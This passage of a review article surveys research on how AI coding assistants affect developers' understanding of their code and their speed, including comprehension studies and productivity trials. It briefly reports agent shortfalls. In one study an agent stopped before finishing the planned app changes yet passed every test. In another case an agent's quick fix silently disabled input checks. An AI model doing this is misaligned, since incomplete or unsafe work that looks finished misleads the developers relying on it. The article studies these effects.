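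*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compares Aporia with Claude Code, which usually writes a plan for the developer to approve. Both tools ran on the same model. In a crossover experiment, 14 programmers, six of them professionals, added features to a system that manages papers for academic conferences. One task was to control who could see a paper, its authors and its reviews.

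Afterwards, the participants described from memory the rules they had implemented, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the described rules contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Each person described 10 or 11 rules, so this is an average of about 0.5 wrong beliefs per person with Aporia and 1.25 with Claude Code. One participant was sure that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the paper itself.

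Such a wrong belief could be serious in production, where a developer might tell a hospital or a university that its records are private when they aren't. But the result may not mean that Aporia's users understood the code better. They may have described what they had asked for rather than the code, and Aporia's tests may have made the agent follow their requests more closely. Either would reduce the number of contradictions. The statistical model also doesn't account for differences between participants, so the result looks more certain than a sample of 14 people can justify.

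People made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and nine of the 14 participants said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of. After using Claude Code, seven began to doubt their designs when the survey asked them to describe what they had built. One said of the many possible cases, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." However, one Aporia user admitted to just clicking "yes" on some questions, and 11 people said they didn't always engage with the tests either assistant wrote.

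Aporia's questions cover only the part of structuring that concerns behaviour a test can check, such as who may see a review. A developer could answer all of them without learning whether the program enforces a rule like that in one place or several. Several participants said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

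### A map of the program

Vibe-GUIDE, another experimental tool, shows the structure that Aporia leaves out. It draws a program as a diagram of up to eight functional parts, with labelled arrows showing how they work together, and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers three 15-minute tasks in the same program. Half had the diagram beside the chat, and the others had only the chat. Both groups then answered questions about the program. They could still look at it but couldn't ask the agent anything.

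The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. With eight people in each group, these scores don't rule out a considerable effect in either direction. Both groups earned 44 points in total. The diagram group earned 37 for explaining how parts of the program were related and 7 for saying exactly where something was in the code. The chat group earned 27 and 17.

Chou and colleagues argue that knowing how parts of the code relate matters more than knowing where they are, because a developer can search for a forgotten location but may have to read several files to work out how the parts fit together. That is sensible, but the diagram group could look at a picture of the relationships while answering, so their extra points may come from having a good reference rather than a better mental model. At work the difference might not matter, as long as the diagram stays accurate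 and available.

The chat group's later tasks took a median of 4.5 minutes longer than its first, while the diagram group's times hardly changed. The diagram may have helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. But the researchers hadn't planned to test for this difference in times, and they looked at many other measures.

People with either interface could give the agent a task without understanding it. Participants in both groups pasted the task description into the agent, and every attempt passed all the tests. All eight participants with the diagram admitted that they had accepted some changes without really checking them.

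### Plans, specifications and small changes

Developers can make decisions early without an experimental tool. Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and proposes changes for approval before it edits anything. Some developers write a specification first, or ask for one small change at a time. These methods are often recommended, but researchers have hardly tested whether they improve how well developers understand the code. Balepur and colleagues list plan mode among the remedies that still need testing.

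The closest experiment is in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which introduces a tool that marks a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. Sixteen people planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they spent 18 minutes reviewing and revising the plan, compared with 8.2 minutes in plan mode, and made more requests about what the software should do and how to test it. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

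Participants' answers to three comprehension questions showed no significant difference. Three questions are too few to rule out a gain, but the result is a reason to be careful with tools that make people feel better informed. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without supervision. If their understanding hadn't improved, that extra confidence could be harmful.

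Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans and also build the features 16 times without a plan. Every version passed the tests, so current agents evidently didn't need an approved plan to produce passing code for features of this size. However, the tests didn't cover the screens. One version passed every test even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

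A plan helps people understand a program only if they think about the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten other practitioners before designing Waypoint, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or gave the review little attention. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo the change. One had skipped a section and would have saved 30 minutes during deployment by reading it.

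Students can also leave specifications to the agent. In six of the student projects that Pinto and colleagues studied, agents had committed every specification. One student's entire prompt was "you can write the spec". Across the projects, only 39% of the lines added came from changes that referred to a specification. A student can nominally work from specifications while the agent decides both what to build and how.

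Practitioners report benefits when they do the planning themselves. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had a very clear idea of the features, the architecture and the technical decisions after planning. Another, in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), found code much easier to review when it followed a specification they had written. These accounts fit the idea that making decisions builds a mental model, but they come from people who chose to plan, and there was no comparison.

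*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and 266 code repositories, and notes that earlier evidence came largely from companies selling the tools. The practitioners said agents behaved more reliably with a specification, but planning and reviewing took more work. Implementation details in a specification may help an agent, but they can soon go out of date. A developer who relied on an outdated specification to understand the program could misunderstand it without realizing.

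Researchers have studied how plans affect agents more than how they affect people. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which suitable plans helped agents resolve problems, while poor ones were worse than no plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) still considers it an open question whether the plan files that teams keep with their code improve results. It suggests comparing how quickly teams accept changes, and how often they later undo them, with and without a plan.

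The evidence that small changes improve understanding is no stronger. In earlier experiments, students who took code in smaller pieces or accepted it file by file tended to do better, but they had chosen to work that way. Researchers could test the effect of change size by having an agent build the same feature for each developer, in either one large change or ten small ones, and then asking them to predict the effect of a further change.

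Assistants' own learning modes are meant to involve the user more. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and practice, nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in comprehension.

### Taking the assistant away

Sankaranarayanan's participants had to repair their programs without AI, which is unusual in late 2026. A developer whose courses kept disappearing would describe the problem to an agent, which would probably find the missing `await` within minutes. One could therefore object that the experiment measured a skill developers rarely need. Similarly, a participant in Balepur and colleagues' study asked why they should learn all this when AI could build it.

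*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who, when they can't understand a fault in generated code, ask an AI to diagnose and repair it, then run tests to check that existing features still work. This fixes the fault but doesn't improve their understanding of the code, and it makes them more dependent on having the assistant available.

Balepur and colleagues point out that assistants have outages and that some work is too confidential to share with them. Both problems are real but probably not the most important. Most repairs can wait a few hours, a team can pay for a second assistant, and an organisation with confidential code may be able to run a model on its own computers. An outage during enrolment week would be much worse, but a university could prepare for that without requiring every developer to understand every function.

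A stronger reason to test people without the assistant is Bainbridge's point that they must take over when automation fails. Somebody who can't find a missing `await` in their own program will probably struggle with a fault that an agent couldn't fix. But this is an inference, because the planted fault was simple and a current agent could probably have fixed it. Researchers could test it directly by letting all participants use an agent on faults that it had repeatedly failed to fix.

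When an agent offers a repair, somebody still has to judge it. Suppose a developer reports that courses disappear when students refresh the page, and the agent responds by storing the list in the browser. The courses no longer disappear, so the repair seems to work, but the university still has no record of the enrolments. A developer who knows that enrolments count only if the server records them would reject this repair, even if they couldn't have written a better one. A good agent would usually avoid this mistake, but a developer who checks only the screen wouldn't notice if it happened.

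Accountability is another reason to understand code. The review *Vibe Coding* reports that the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes and doesn't let an AI agent sign them off. During a 90-day "code safety reset", Amazon required two people to review changes to around 335 critical systems. These rules make people responsible for the code, but they haven't been tested as remedies for cognitive debt. A reviewer who has to answer for the enrolment system needs to know which record is authoritative and what happens when a request fails, but may not need to be able to repair the system alone in 30 minutes.

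## Trials of speed and later maintenance

Explaining, planning and reviewing take up some of the time an assistant saves, so whether they are worth doing depends partly on how much it saves. In trials, developers using assistants took anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more. Assistants seem to have helped most with small new programs and least with large ones that the developer already knew well. These trials used tools that are now out of date, and developers probably save more time today.

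It is less certain whether the time saving lasts. In one experiment, developers took about as long to extend somebody else's program whether or not AI had helped to write it. But the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

### A web server in 71 minutes

The claim that AI makes programmers "55% faster" comes from a single exercise. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. The researchers asked all of them to write a toy web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to about half, chosen at random. The server only had to read a text request for a file and return the file or the right error code. Participants started from a skeleton program and could see the 12 tests their code had to pass.

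Participants who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (uncertainty range 21% to 89%). Those with Copilot worked more than twice as fast, so "55% faster" understates the difference. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the averages leave out about a quarter of the participants.

*Vibe Coding* reports that this productivity figure appears more often than any other in the sources it reviews. The exercise was a good model of building a throwaway prototype, but not of most other programming. Participants were paid $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had no incentive to spend time making the code maintainable by somebody else. The researchers did not examine the code's quality beyond the tests.

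### Gains inside large companies

Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and chose at random who got Copilot. They report that developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week over periods of two to eight months, and that junior developers gained more than senior ones.

A "task" here was a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The random draw makes it likely that Copilot caused the increase in pull requests, but developers can also raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The experiments did not measure code quality directly. The closest measure was how often the code built successfully, which fell at Accenture but did not change across the three companies combined.

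The 26% figure also combines companies with different results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

Google timed 96 of its engineers on a task closer to their everyday work (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to extend unfamiliar code, 474 lines in ten files, so that a fictional product would record its messages in Google's storage system. Half of them, chosen at random, could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description.

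The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. After adjusting for seniority and working habits, Paradis and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 21%. The uncertainty range runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so this estimate falls just short of statistical significance, although a simpler, unadjusted comparison was significant. Paradis and colleagues were testing their own company's tools, as were several of the researchers in the Copilot exercise.

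### Slower in their own code

In early 2025, METR tested 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew very well, paying them $150 an hour to carry on with their usual work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

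The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A random draw then decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Because they defined the tasks before the draw, they could not look more productive by splitting one into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

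Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Participants in the web server exercise underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was much larger. Developers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much time they save, or even whether they save any.

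That mistaken belief may also explain how an optional tool could slow developers down, since they had no reason to stop using something that seemed to help. They spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of generated code. More than half said they often had to make major changes to it. But on tasks where they could use AI, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, so careful reading can't explain the whole slowdown.

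### New code and familiar code

Code assistants saved developers 56% of their time on a new toy program and about 21% on unfamiliar company code, but developers took 19% longer with them on code they knew well. This suggests that assistants help less when developers know the code, but the trials also used different tools, people and pay, so familiarity may not be the main reason for the difference.

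METR's trial offers some evidence that developers' familiarity with a task affects how much AI helps. AI slowed them down more on kinds of jobs they had done before and on jobs they could do from memory. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a developer's work, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about such subsets, and say only that their results are consistent with large savings on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

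The explanation makes sense, though. When developers write a toy web server, the instructions contain nearly everything they need to know, and a model has probably seen many similar servers in training. A newcomer adding a waitlist to a university's enrolment system must first find where the program enforces the limit of thirty places, and an agent can do that search. The developer who wrote the limit already knows where it is, and may also know that next year's fee calculation relies on records of students who have left. An assistant saves this developer less searching, and they have to explain things to it that they would otherwise take into account themselves.

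One of METR's participants reported that the model lacked information about what data the code would have to handle, so it could not identify a particular line that had to stay to support older versions.

Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often do the main part of a task correctly on their own, but left out documentation, tests or the project's required style. A prototype built for one meeting can do without all three, but in production a developer has to add what is missing, which uses up some of the time saved.

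This suggests that prototypes benefit most from an assistant's speed, at least with tools like those in the trials. It also makes an assistant's effect on speed harder to measure over the life of a program. METR's participants were fast without AI partly because they understood their projects. If a team keeps a prototype that nobody read, nobody will have that advantage when the code first needs changing. An assistant will then seem to save a lot of time because the team would be so slow without it, but part of that saving would only make up for knowledge the team never acquired.

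### The 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and gave reasons not to trust the results.

| | Change in time with AI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
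| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature, where AI might be expected to help more, yet their measured time saving was smaller. This is some evidence against the familiarity explanation, but the ranges overlap, and METR thinks the experiment missed much of the work where AI helps most.

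Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

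Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight would take two hours each by hand, and AI shortens them by 5%. The other two would take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small jobs to the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%.

The 66% may be too high, however. Without AI, the developer might have decided that the two big jobs weren't worth 40 hours and never started them. In that case, using AI led to two extra pieces of work instead of saving 36 hours.

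METR also found it hard to measure how long a job takes when developers use agents. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run agents on several jobs at once. If an agent works for an hour while the developer does something else, the job takes an hour by the clock but perhaps ten minutes of the developer's attention.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its own figures likely understated the gain, though it could not say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing developers and jobs and arrived at a saving of about 20%. It deliberately used high values to explore how much selection might matter, and did not present the result as a best guess.

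Agents have improved considerably since METR collected these data, so neither the 19% slowdown nor the later estimates describe developers in late 2026. The more recent evidence in favour of agents is mostly indirect. In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, for example, students with an agent finished their first version sooner, but the agent ran on an old model and the other group had only the restricted chatbot.

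In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described familiar work that they now did faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been beyond their skills or not worth the effort. These are self-reports, and the question invited people to think of something new. But if many developers now build things they otherwise wouldn't have built, a trial that times the same job with and without AI will miss part of the benefit. Prototypes are an obvious example, because developers often wouldn't build one if they couldn't do it quickly.

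METR has also turned to other methods, including a survey described in May (METR, 2026) that asks separately how much faster AI makes people and how much more value they produce. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on code assistants, while a typical study used only five. They concluded that assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't yet justify a simple answer for every setting.

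### Somebody else extends the code

Borg and colleagues tested what happens after the first developer has finished. Their experiment had two phases, and 151 volunteers completed it, 95% of them professional developers. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and used a small Java web application for finding recipes.

In the first phase, participants extended the recipe search to take time into account. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI. This comparison was not randomised, because Borg and colleagues let participants work the way they preferred. The AI group had more Java beginners, which may have hidden part of the benefit. It also had more habitual users of assistants, who saved more than half the time according to a statistical model.

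The second phase was a randomised trial. Seventy-five new participants each received a program from the first phase and had to change its search, without using AI, to take cost into account. Forty received code written with AI help, and 35 received code written without it.

| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 min | 173 min |
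| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Individual times varied so much that the 37-minute gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with AI-assisted code would have been faster only about 54% of the time. The uncertainty range for the difference in medians runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code.

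The experiment found no sign that AI had made the code harder to maintain, but it could reliably detect only large effects. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of these had to estimate their own working time. Some spent hours learning Java tools or tidying the whole program, while others made the smallest change that would pass.

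The overall quality scores were similar, but four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each in the first phase, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One submission had 10,788 new lines, mostly comments, tests and a library, and still got the second-highest quality score among the first-phase programs. A score that averages over files can stay high while the program becomes much larger, which gives the next developer more to read.

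Three of the researchers work for a consultancy that sells AI-assisted software development, and another works for the company that makes the quality score. However, they published their plan in advance and do not claim that AI improved maintenance.

### Good code and a weaker understanding

These results don't conflict with the experiments in which people understood generated code less well, because those experiments tested the people using AI, while Borg and colleagues tested the code that AI users produced. Everyone in the second phase was new to the program they received, so they had to work out how it handled a search however well its first developer had understood it.

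Borg and colleagues compared code written with AI and code written without it, using participants who had never seen either. Oertel and colleagues' participants had a head start in code they had written themselves. AI could reduce that head start for the original developer even if it made no difference in Borg and colleagues' comparison.

How much this matters depends on who makes the next change. A developer who builds the enrolment page and then maintains it for three years could use that head start repeatedly, but most of it is lost if they hand the page to another team and leave the university, no matter how they wrote the code.

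Most handovers are less abrupt than the one in the experiment, and the new team can usually question the first developer, who will have fewer answers if an agent made the decisions. The experiment couldn't detect this problem because participants in the second phase couldn't question the first developers. They also couldn't ask an agent, which most developers would now do.

Borg and colleagues draw the same distinction. They found no general increase in technical debt, but warn that software organisations may build up cognitive debt. Their experiment doesn't test for cognitive debt. Researchers could do so by bringing the first-phase participants back after a few months and asking them to extend their own programs.

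### One later change or fifty

Even a small delay per change can outweigh the time saved on the first version if the program changes often enough. The net saving is the time saved on the first version minus the total extra time spent on later changes.

Suppose an assistant saves 60 minutes on the first version, about what a 30.7% reduction would save on a job of three and a quarter hours. The extra times in the first three rows of this table are also assumed. The last two rows use the worst end of Borg and colleagues' uncertainty range and their observed difference, and assume that every later change is like the one in their experiment.

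| Effect on each later change | Net result after 1 change | Net result after 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute longer | 59 min saved | 10 min saved |
| 5 minutes longer | 55 min saved | 3 h 10 min lost |
| 15 minutes longer | 45 min saved | 11 h 30 min lost |
| 38 minutes longer | 22 min saved | 30 h 40 min lost |
| 37 minutes shorter | 1 h 37 min saved | 31 h 50 min saved |

If a program changes only once, the assistant saves time overall unless it adds more than an hour to that change. With 50 changes, the break-even point is 72 extra seconds per change. No experiment described so far could reliably detect an effect that small. Borg and colleagues' results are compatible with losing about 30 hours over 50 changes and with saving more than 30, so a team can't use them to determine whether the assistant will save time over the life of a production system.

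The table assumes that developers make all later changes by hand. An assistant may save time on those changes too. If it saves ten minutes per change, also an assumed value, weaker understanding would have to add more than 11.2 minutes per change to outweigh the total time saved after 50 changes. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on agents throughout, provided that they keep saving time as the program grows.

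The extra time might also grow. Suppose poor understanding adds one minute to the first change, and half a minute more with each change after it, because the developer keeps accepting code they don't know. The assistant still saves ten minutes each time. From the 20th change onwards, each change takes longer than it would have by hand, but the earlier savings keep the developer ahead overall until the 37th. A team could therefore use an assistant for months and correctly report that it had saved time so far, even though it was now slowing them down.

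These numbers only illustrate what could happen. The extra time could equally shrink, because people learn about a program by changing it and better agents may make a lack of understanding less of a problem. The calculation also leaves out harm that has little to do with developers' time, such as a mistake that exposes students' records.

Nobody knows at the start how many changes a prototype will go through. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the university will keep the enrolment page and change it 50 times, and that otherwise it will delete the page unchanged. The average number of later changes is then five, so the assistant breaks even at 12 extra minutes per change, compared with 72 seconds if all 50 changes were certain.

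The developer can also wait to see whether the university adopts the page before studying its code. If studying it would take five hours and there is a one in ten chance of having to do so, the average time spent is 30 minutes, half of what the assistant saved. This works only if somebody sets aside the five hours when the university adopts the page, and if studying the code then gives them most of the understanding they would have gained by building the page.

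## Where in the workflow assistants help

In 2022, when assistants mostly completed code as people typed, Barke and colleagues described two ways developers program with them. In acceleration, the developer already knows the next step and uses the assistant to get there faster, for example by having it complete the line that saves a new status for waiting students. In exploration, the developer doesn't know what to do next and uses the assistant to find out what is possible, as when someone who has never sent an email from a program asks how to do it.

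*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), in its summary of this work, compares acceleration to a smart autocomplete that developers judge against what they already expect. This is the safer way to accept code because the developer has already decided what to do and can tell when a suggestion departs from that decision. A developer who is exploring how to send email from a program may learn how it works or may just copy the answer. Agents can also carry out the next ten steps for a developer who doesn't know what those steps are and never asks.

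### Use, reported help and measured help

Most developers now use AI. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. In a mid-2026 JetBrains survey, nine in ten used coding agents at least once a week. These figures don't show which tasks developers give to AI or whether it improves the work.

Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to their August 2026 survey, and about 9% replied. Of those whose answers they analysed, 89% said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit", and nobody said it didn't help at all. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 people at a technology company and reviews 35 earlier surveys. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) draws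 on interviews with 22 designers, engineers, product managers and others in May and June 2025. Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small application.

The table combines their findings with those from the student project that Pinto and colleagues studied and the trials in earlier sections. The studies address such different questions that their percentages can't be ranked against each other. A dash means there is no separate figure.

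| Stage | Use | Reported help | Measured help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an idea | 7.9% of the Microsoft answers mention wider exploration | Prototypes in hours instead of weeks | 56% less time on a toy web server (2022) |
| Design | Agents committed 69% of the specifications in a student course | Several approaches compared before choosing | – |
| Scaffolding and routine code | Main use for 47% of those who answered this question in the company survey | Two sizeable changes in a day | About 21% less time at Google (2024), though possibly no saving |
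| Tests | Behind code generation and code understanding in the company survey | Thorough tests in minutes | Median completeness of 100 instead of 42.5, with 12 students |
| Debugging | – | A "huge task" reduced to a few prompts | – |
| Refactoring | – | Old functions rewritten in days | – |
| Review | – | Faster reviews, but more to review | – |
| Documentation | – | Two days instead of two weeks for a 90-page document | – |

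The right-hand column is mostly empty because trials typically time a whole task. If a developer finishes 20% sooner, the saving could have come from writing the code, testing it or finding a fault. Surveys leave gaps too, since only four of the 35 that Vukovic and colleagues reviewed covered quality assurance. Most dealt with generating code, writing tests, debugging or explaining code.

### Exploring an idea

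Product teams often used to start with a designer drawing polished screens in a tool such as Figma, collecting everyone's comments and passing the result to engineers. Several of the people Li and colleagues interviewed now start with a program that runs. One of them, a user researcher, didn't care about appearance at that point: "I just want to make sure the functionality is there."

Faster prototyping can change when people commit to an idea. A Microsoft developer could build a useful prototype in a few hours, whereas a sketch of the concept would once have taken weeks. Another now checks three or four approaches before choosing one, instead of going with the first plausible one. For the university's waitlist, a team could build one version that offers a free place to the next student in line and another that emails everyone waiting, then show both to students the same afternoon.

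Making attempts easier also has drawbacks. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees said a decent first answer could make people skip the "harder, messier exploration" that leads to creative breakthroughs. Another said they could spend a whole day trying small changes and still be unhappy with the result. None of these studies measured whether faster prototyping led to a better product. The web server trial is the nearest substitute, but its participants knew exactly what to build, while a team exploring an idea is still trying to find that out.

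Some people also think a good deal before they prompt. One interviewee said that asking for "a glass of water" was too vague, and that it worked better to specify the water, the amount, the glass and its shape separately. Breaking up a request like this is close to structuring, but it deals with the parts a user can see. A developer could do it carefully without considering where the program enforces the limit of thirty places.

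### Design

Assistants are useful for listing options. Microsoft developers described asking for several designs with the pros and cons of each. *Impact and Implications of Generative AI for Enterprise Architects in Agile Environments* (2025) reviewed 33 studies and found similar opportunities for generating design ideas and prototypes. It also warned that architects who rely too much on AI may get worse at recognising trade-offs and assessing risks. Architects have discussed the issue themselves, for instance in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026).

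Many developers keep some design decisions for themselves. Those Latif and colleagues observed often kept control of the data structure and the authentication code, because mistakes there were too damaging. One wrote all the server code by hand and let AI shape the user interface. No two participants divided the decisions in the same way.

The practitioners' articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed include a recommendation for dividing the work more precisely. The developer writes each function's name, inputs and outputs, and AI fills in the rest. For the enrolment feature, the developer might specify a function that takes a student and a course and returns "enrolled", "course full" or "already enrolled". The developer would then have decided what a second press of the button does before any code existed. The recommendation follows directly from the argument that deciding builds understanding,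 but the review includes no test of it.

Some developers want assistants to handle the design too. When Vukovic and colleagues asked what an ideal assistant would do in the long term, the most common request was that it design a complex project from scratch, across many files. Agents can now do much of this, so developers who make the structural decisions themselves in late 2026 increasingly do so by choice.

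### Scaffolding and routine code

Assistants seem an obvious choice for writing repetitive code and scaffolding (the initial folders, settings and packages a project needs), because thousands of projects need nearly the same thing. The respondents in Vukovic and colleagues' survey who saw little or no gain mostly didn't dispute this. They said the assistant could write standard code but not custom or complex logic, made mistakes, or needed a prompt so detailed that writing the code themselves was no harder.

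Scaffolding went less well in the sessions that Latif and colleagues watched. One developer with 14 years' experience called it the task that suits AI best, then spent longer reorganising the generated folders than others had spent setting up theirs by hand. Setup was also the job participants most often kept for themselves. One did so because the assistant sometimes chose versions that didn't exist or outdated packages, which are easy to avoid at the start but cause more trouble if discovered months later.

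These were a few sessions of under an hour, with tools that people chose themselves, so they can't show that scaffolding by hand is faster. They do show why AI can seem better suited to a stage than it is. Someone who gets a forty-file project in a minute notices how quickly it was generated, but may not count the time spent moving files around.

### Tests and debugging

According to Choudhuri and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khemka and Houck found that developers most wanted AI to take over repetitive work such as writing tests and documentation. Fewer wanted it to write new code, which gave them a sense of accomplishment. The Microsoft study *AI Where It Matters* similarly found that developers wanted AI to reduce drudgery and improve their core work, but limited its use in work that defined their professional identity or depended on relationships.

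One experiment found both the largest benefit and the largest loss of understanding when developers used assistants to write tests. The two may be connected, because a developer writing a test by hand has to work out what the program should do in a particular case, and an assistant removes that step along with the typing.

The number of tests is a poor measure of their value. Fourteen of the 18 student projects that Pinto and colleagues examined included automated tests, although the assignment didn't require any. In another project, where the students needed to reach a target of 100,000 lines, a script had produced 13 files with a thousand tests each. These tests checked facts such as whether 179 is at most 1,000 and never ran any of the application. A student on a different project said their tests kept passing even though parts of the specification hadn't been built.

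Developers' reports on debugging are more mixed. One Microsoft developer said that "once a huge task" now took a couple of prompts. Several of Li and colleagues' interviewees described assistants that kept trying without making progress or broke something else, and one couldn't tell whether a fault came from their prompt, the AI's logic or an earlier change. Those interviews took place more than a year before the Microsoft survey, and agents improved a great deal in between, so the two groups may have been describing different tools.

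Even with a better agent, quick fixes can still cause problems. A respondent to Latif and colleagues' survey reported a fix that silently switched off the checks on users' input. Desikan also mentions a developer who realised during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and had got used to pasting in error messages without working out what they meant. He could presumably still get faults fixed when ChatGPT was available, but he no longer learned anything about his program from them.

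### Refactoring, review and documentation

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. It is easy to postpone because users can't see the difference, and assistants seem to help partly by reducing the effort needed to start. One Microsoft developer now modernises old functions as a side project, whereas the team previously had to set aside time and people for this work.

Several practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend refactoring to recover lost understanding, because "You can't improve something you don't understand." That was a reasonable assumption when people refactored by hand, but an agent can now refactor a module without its owner taking part or learning anything about the code.

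Developers seem to spend much of the saved time reviewing code. One practitioner in the same review says that writing takes less time, reviewing takes more, and delivery time doesn't change. A Microsoft developer was building a tool to split large changes into logical groups, because people can now generate a change that touches 90 files. According to Desikan, Simon Willison can run four agents on four problems at once but is worn out by around 11 a.m.

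Only a quarter of Latif and colleagues' respondents said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. About half of the 41 respondents with more than seven years' experience said they read everything, compared with about one in ten of those with less experience. Experienced developers may have learned to be careful from past failures, or they may read code faster.

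Respondents who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer faults (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may well prevent faults, but respondents rated both their own reading and their own results, and those who like to think of themselves as careful could have answered both questions favourably. All but one of the 116 respondents had at some time accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle fault. One respondent had skimmed a change and approved it because the model's summary was tidy and confident, and concluded that the tone "did the reviewing for me".

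Documentation brought some of the largest reported time savings. A Microsoft developer drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finished it in two days instead of two weeks. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review accepts generated explanations as a starting point, but says they are no "substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

Agents may lead people to write more down. Some Microsoft teams now write specifications in a format that agents can read easily. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that a document written to explain the team's intentions to an agent can also help the next developer understand them. This reduces intent debt only if a person has those intentions and puts them in the document.

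### What people say they no longer understand

The practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review describe developers losing knowledge of their system without noticing until they need it. Developers add new features easily but find it strangely hard to locate a fault in a function from six months ago, and they start to avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. According to one article, an incident can turn from "a ten-minute fix" into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. These accounts come from people who chose to write about the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

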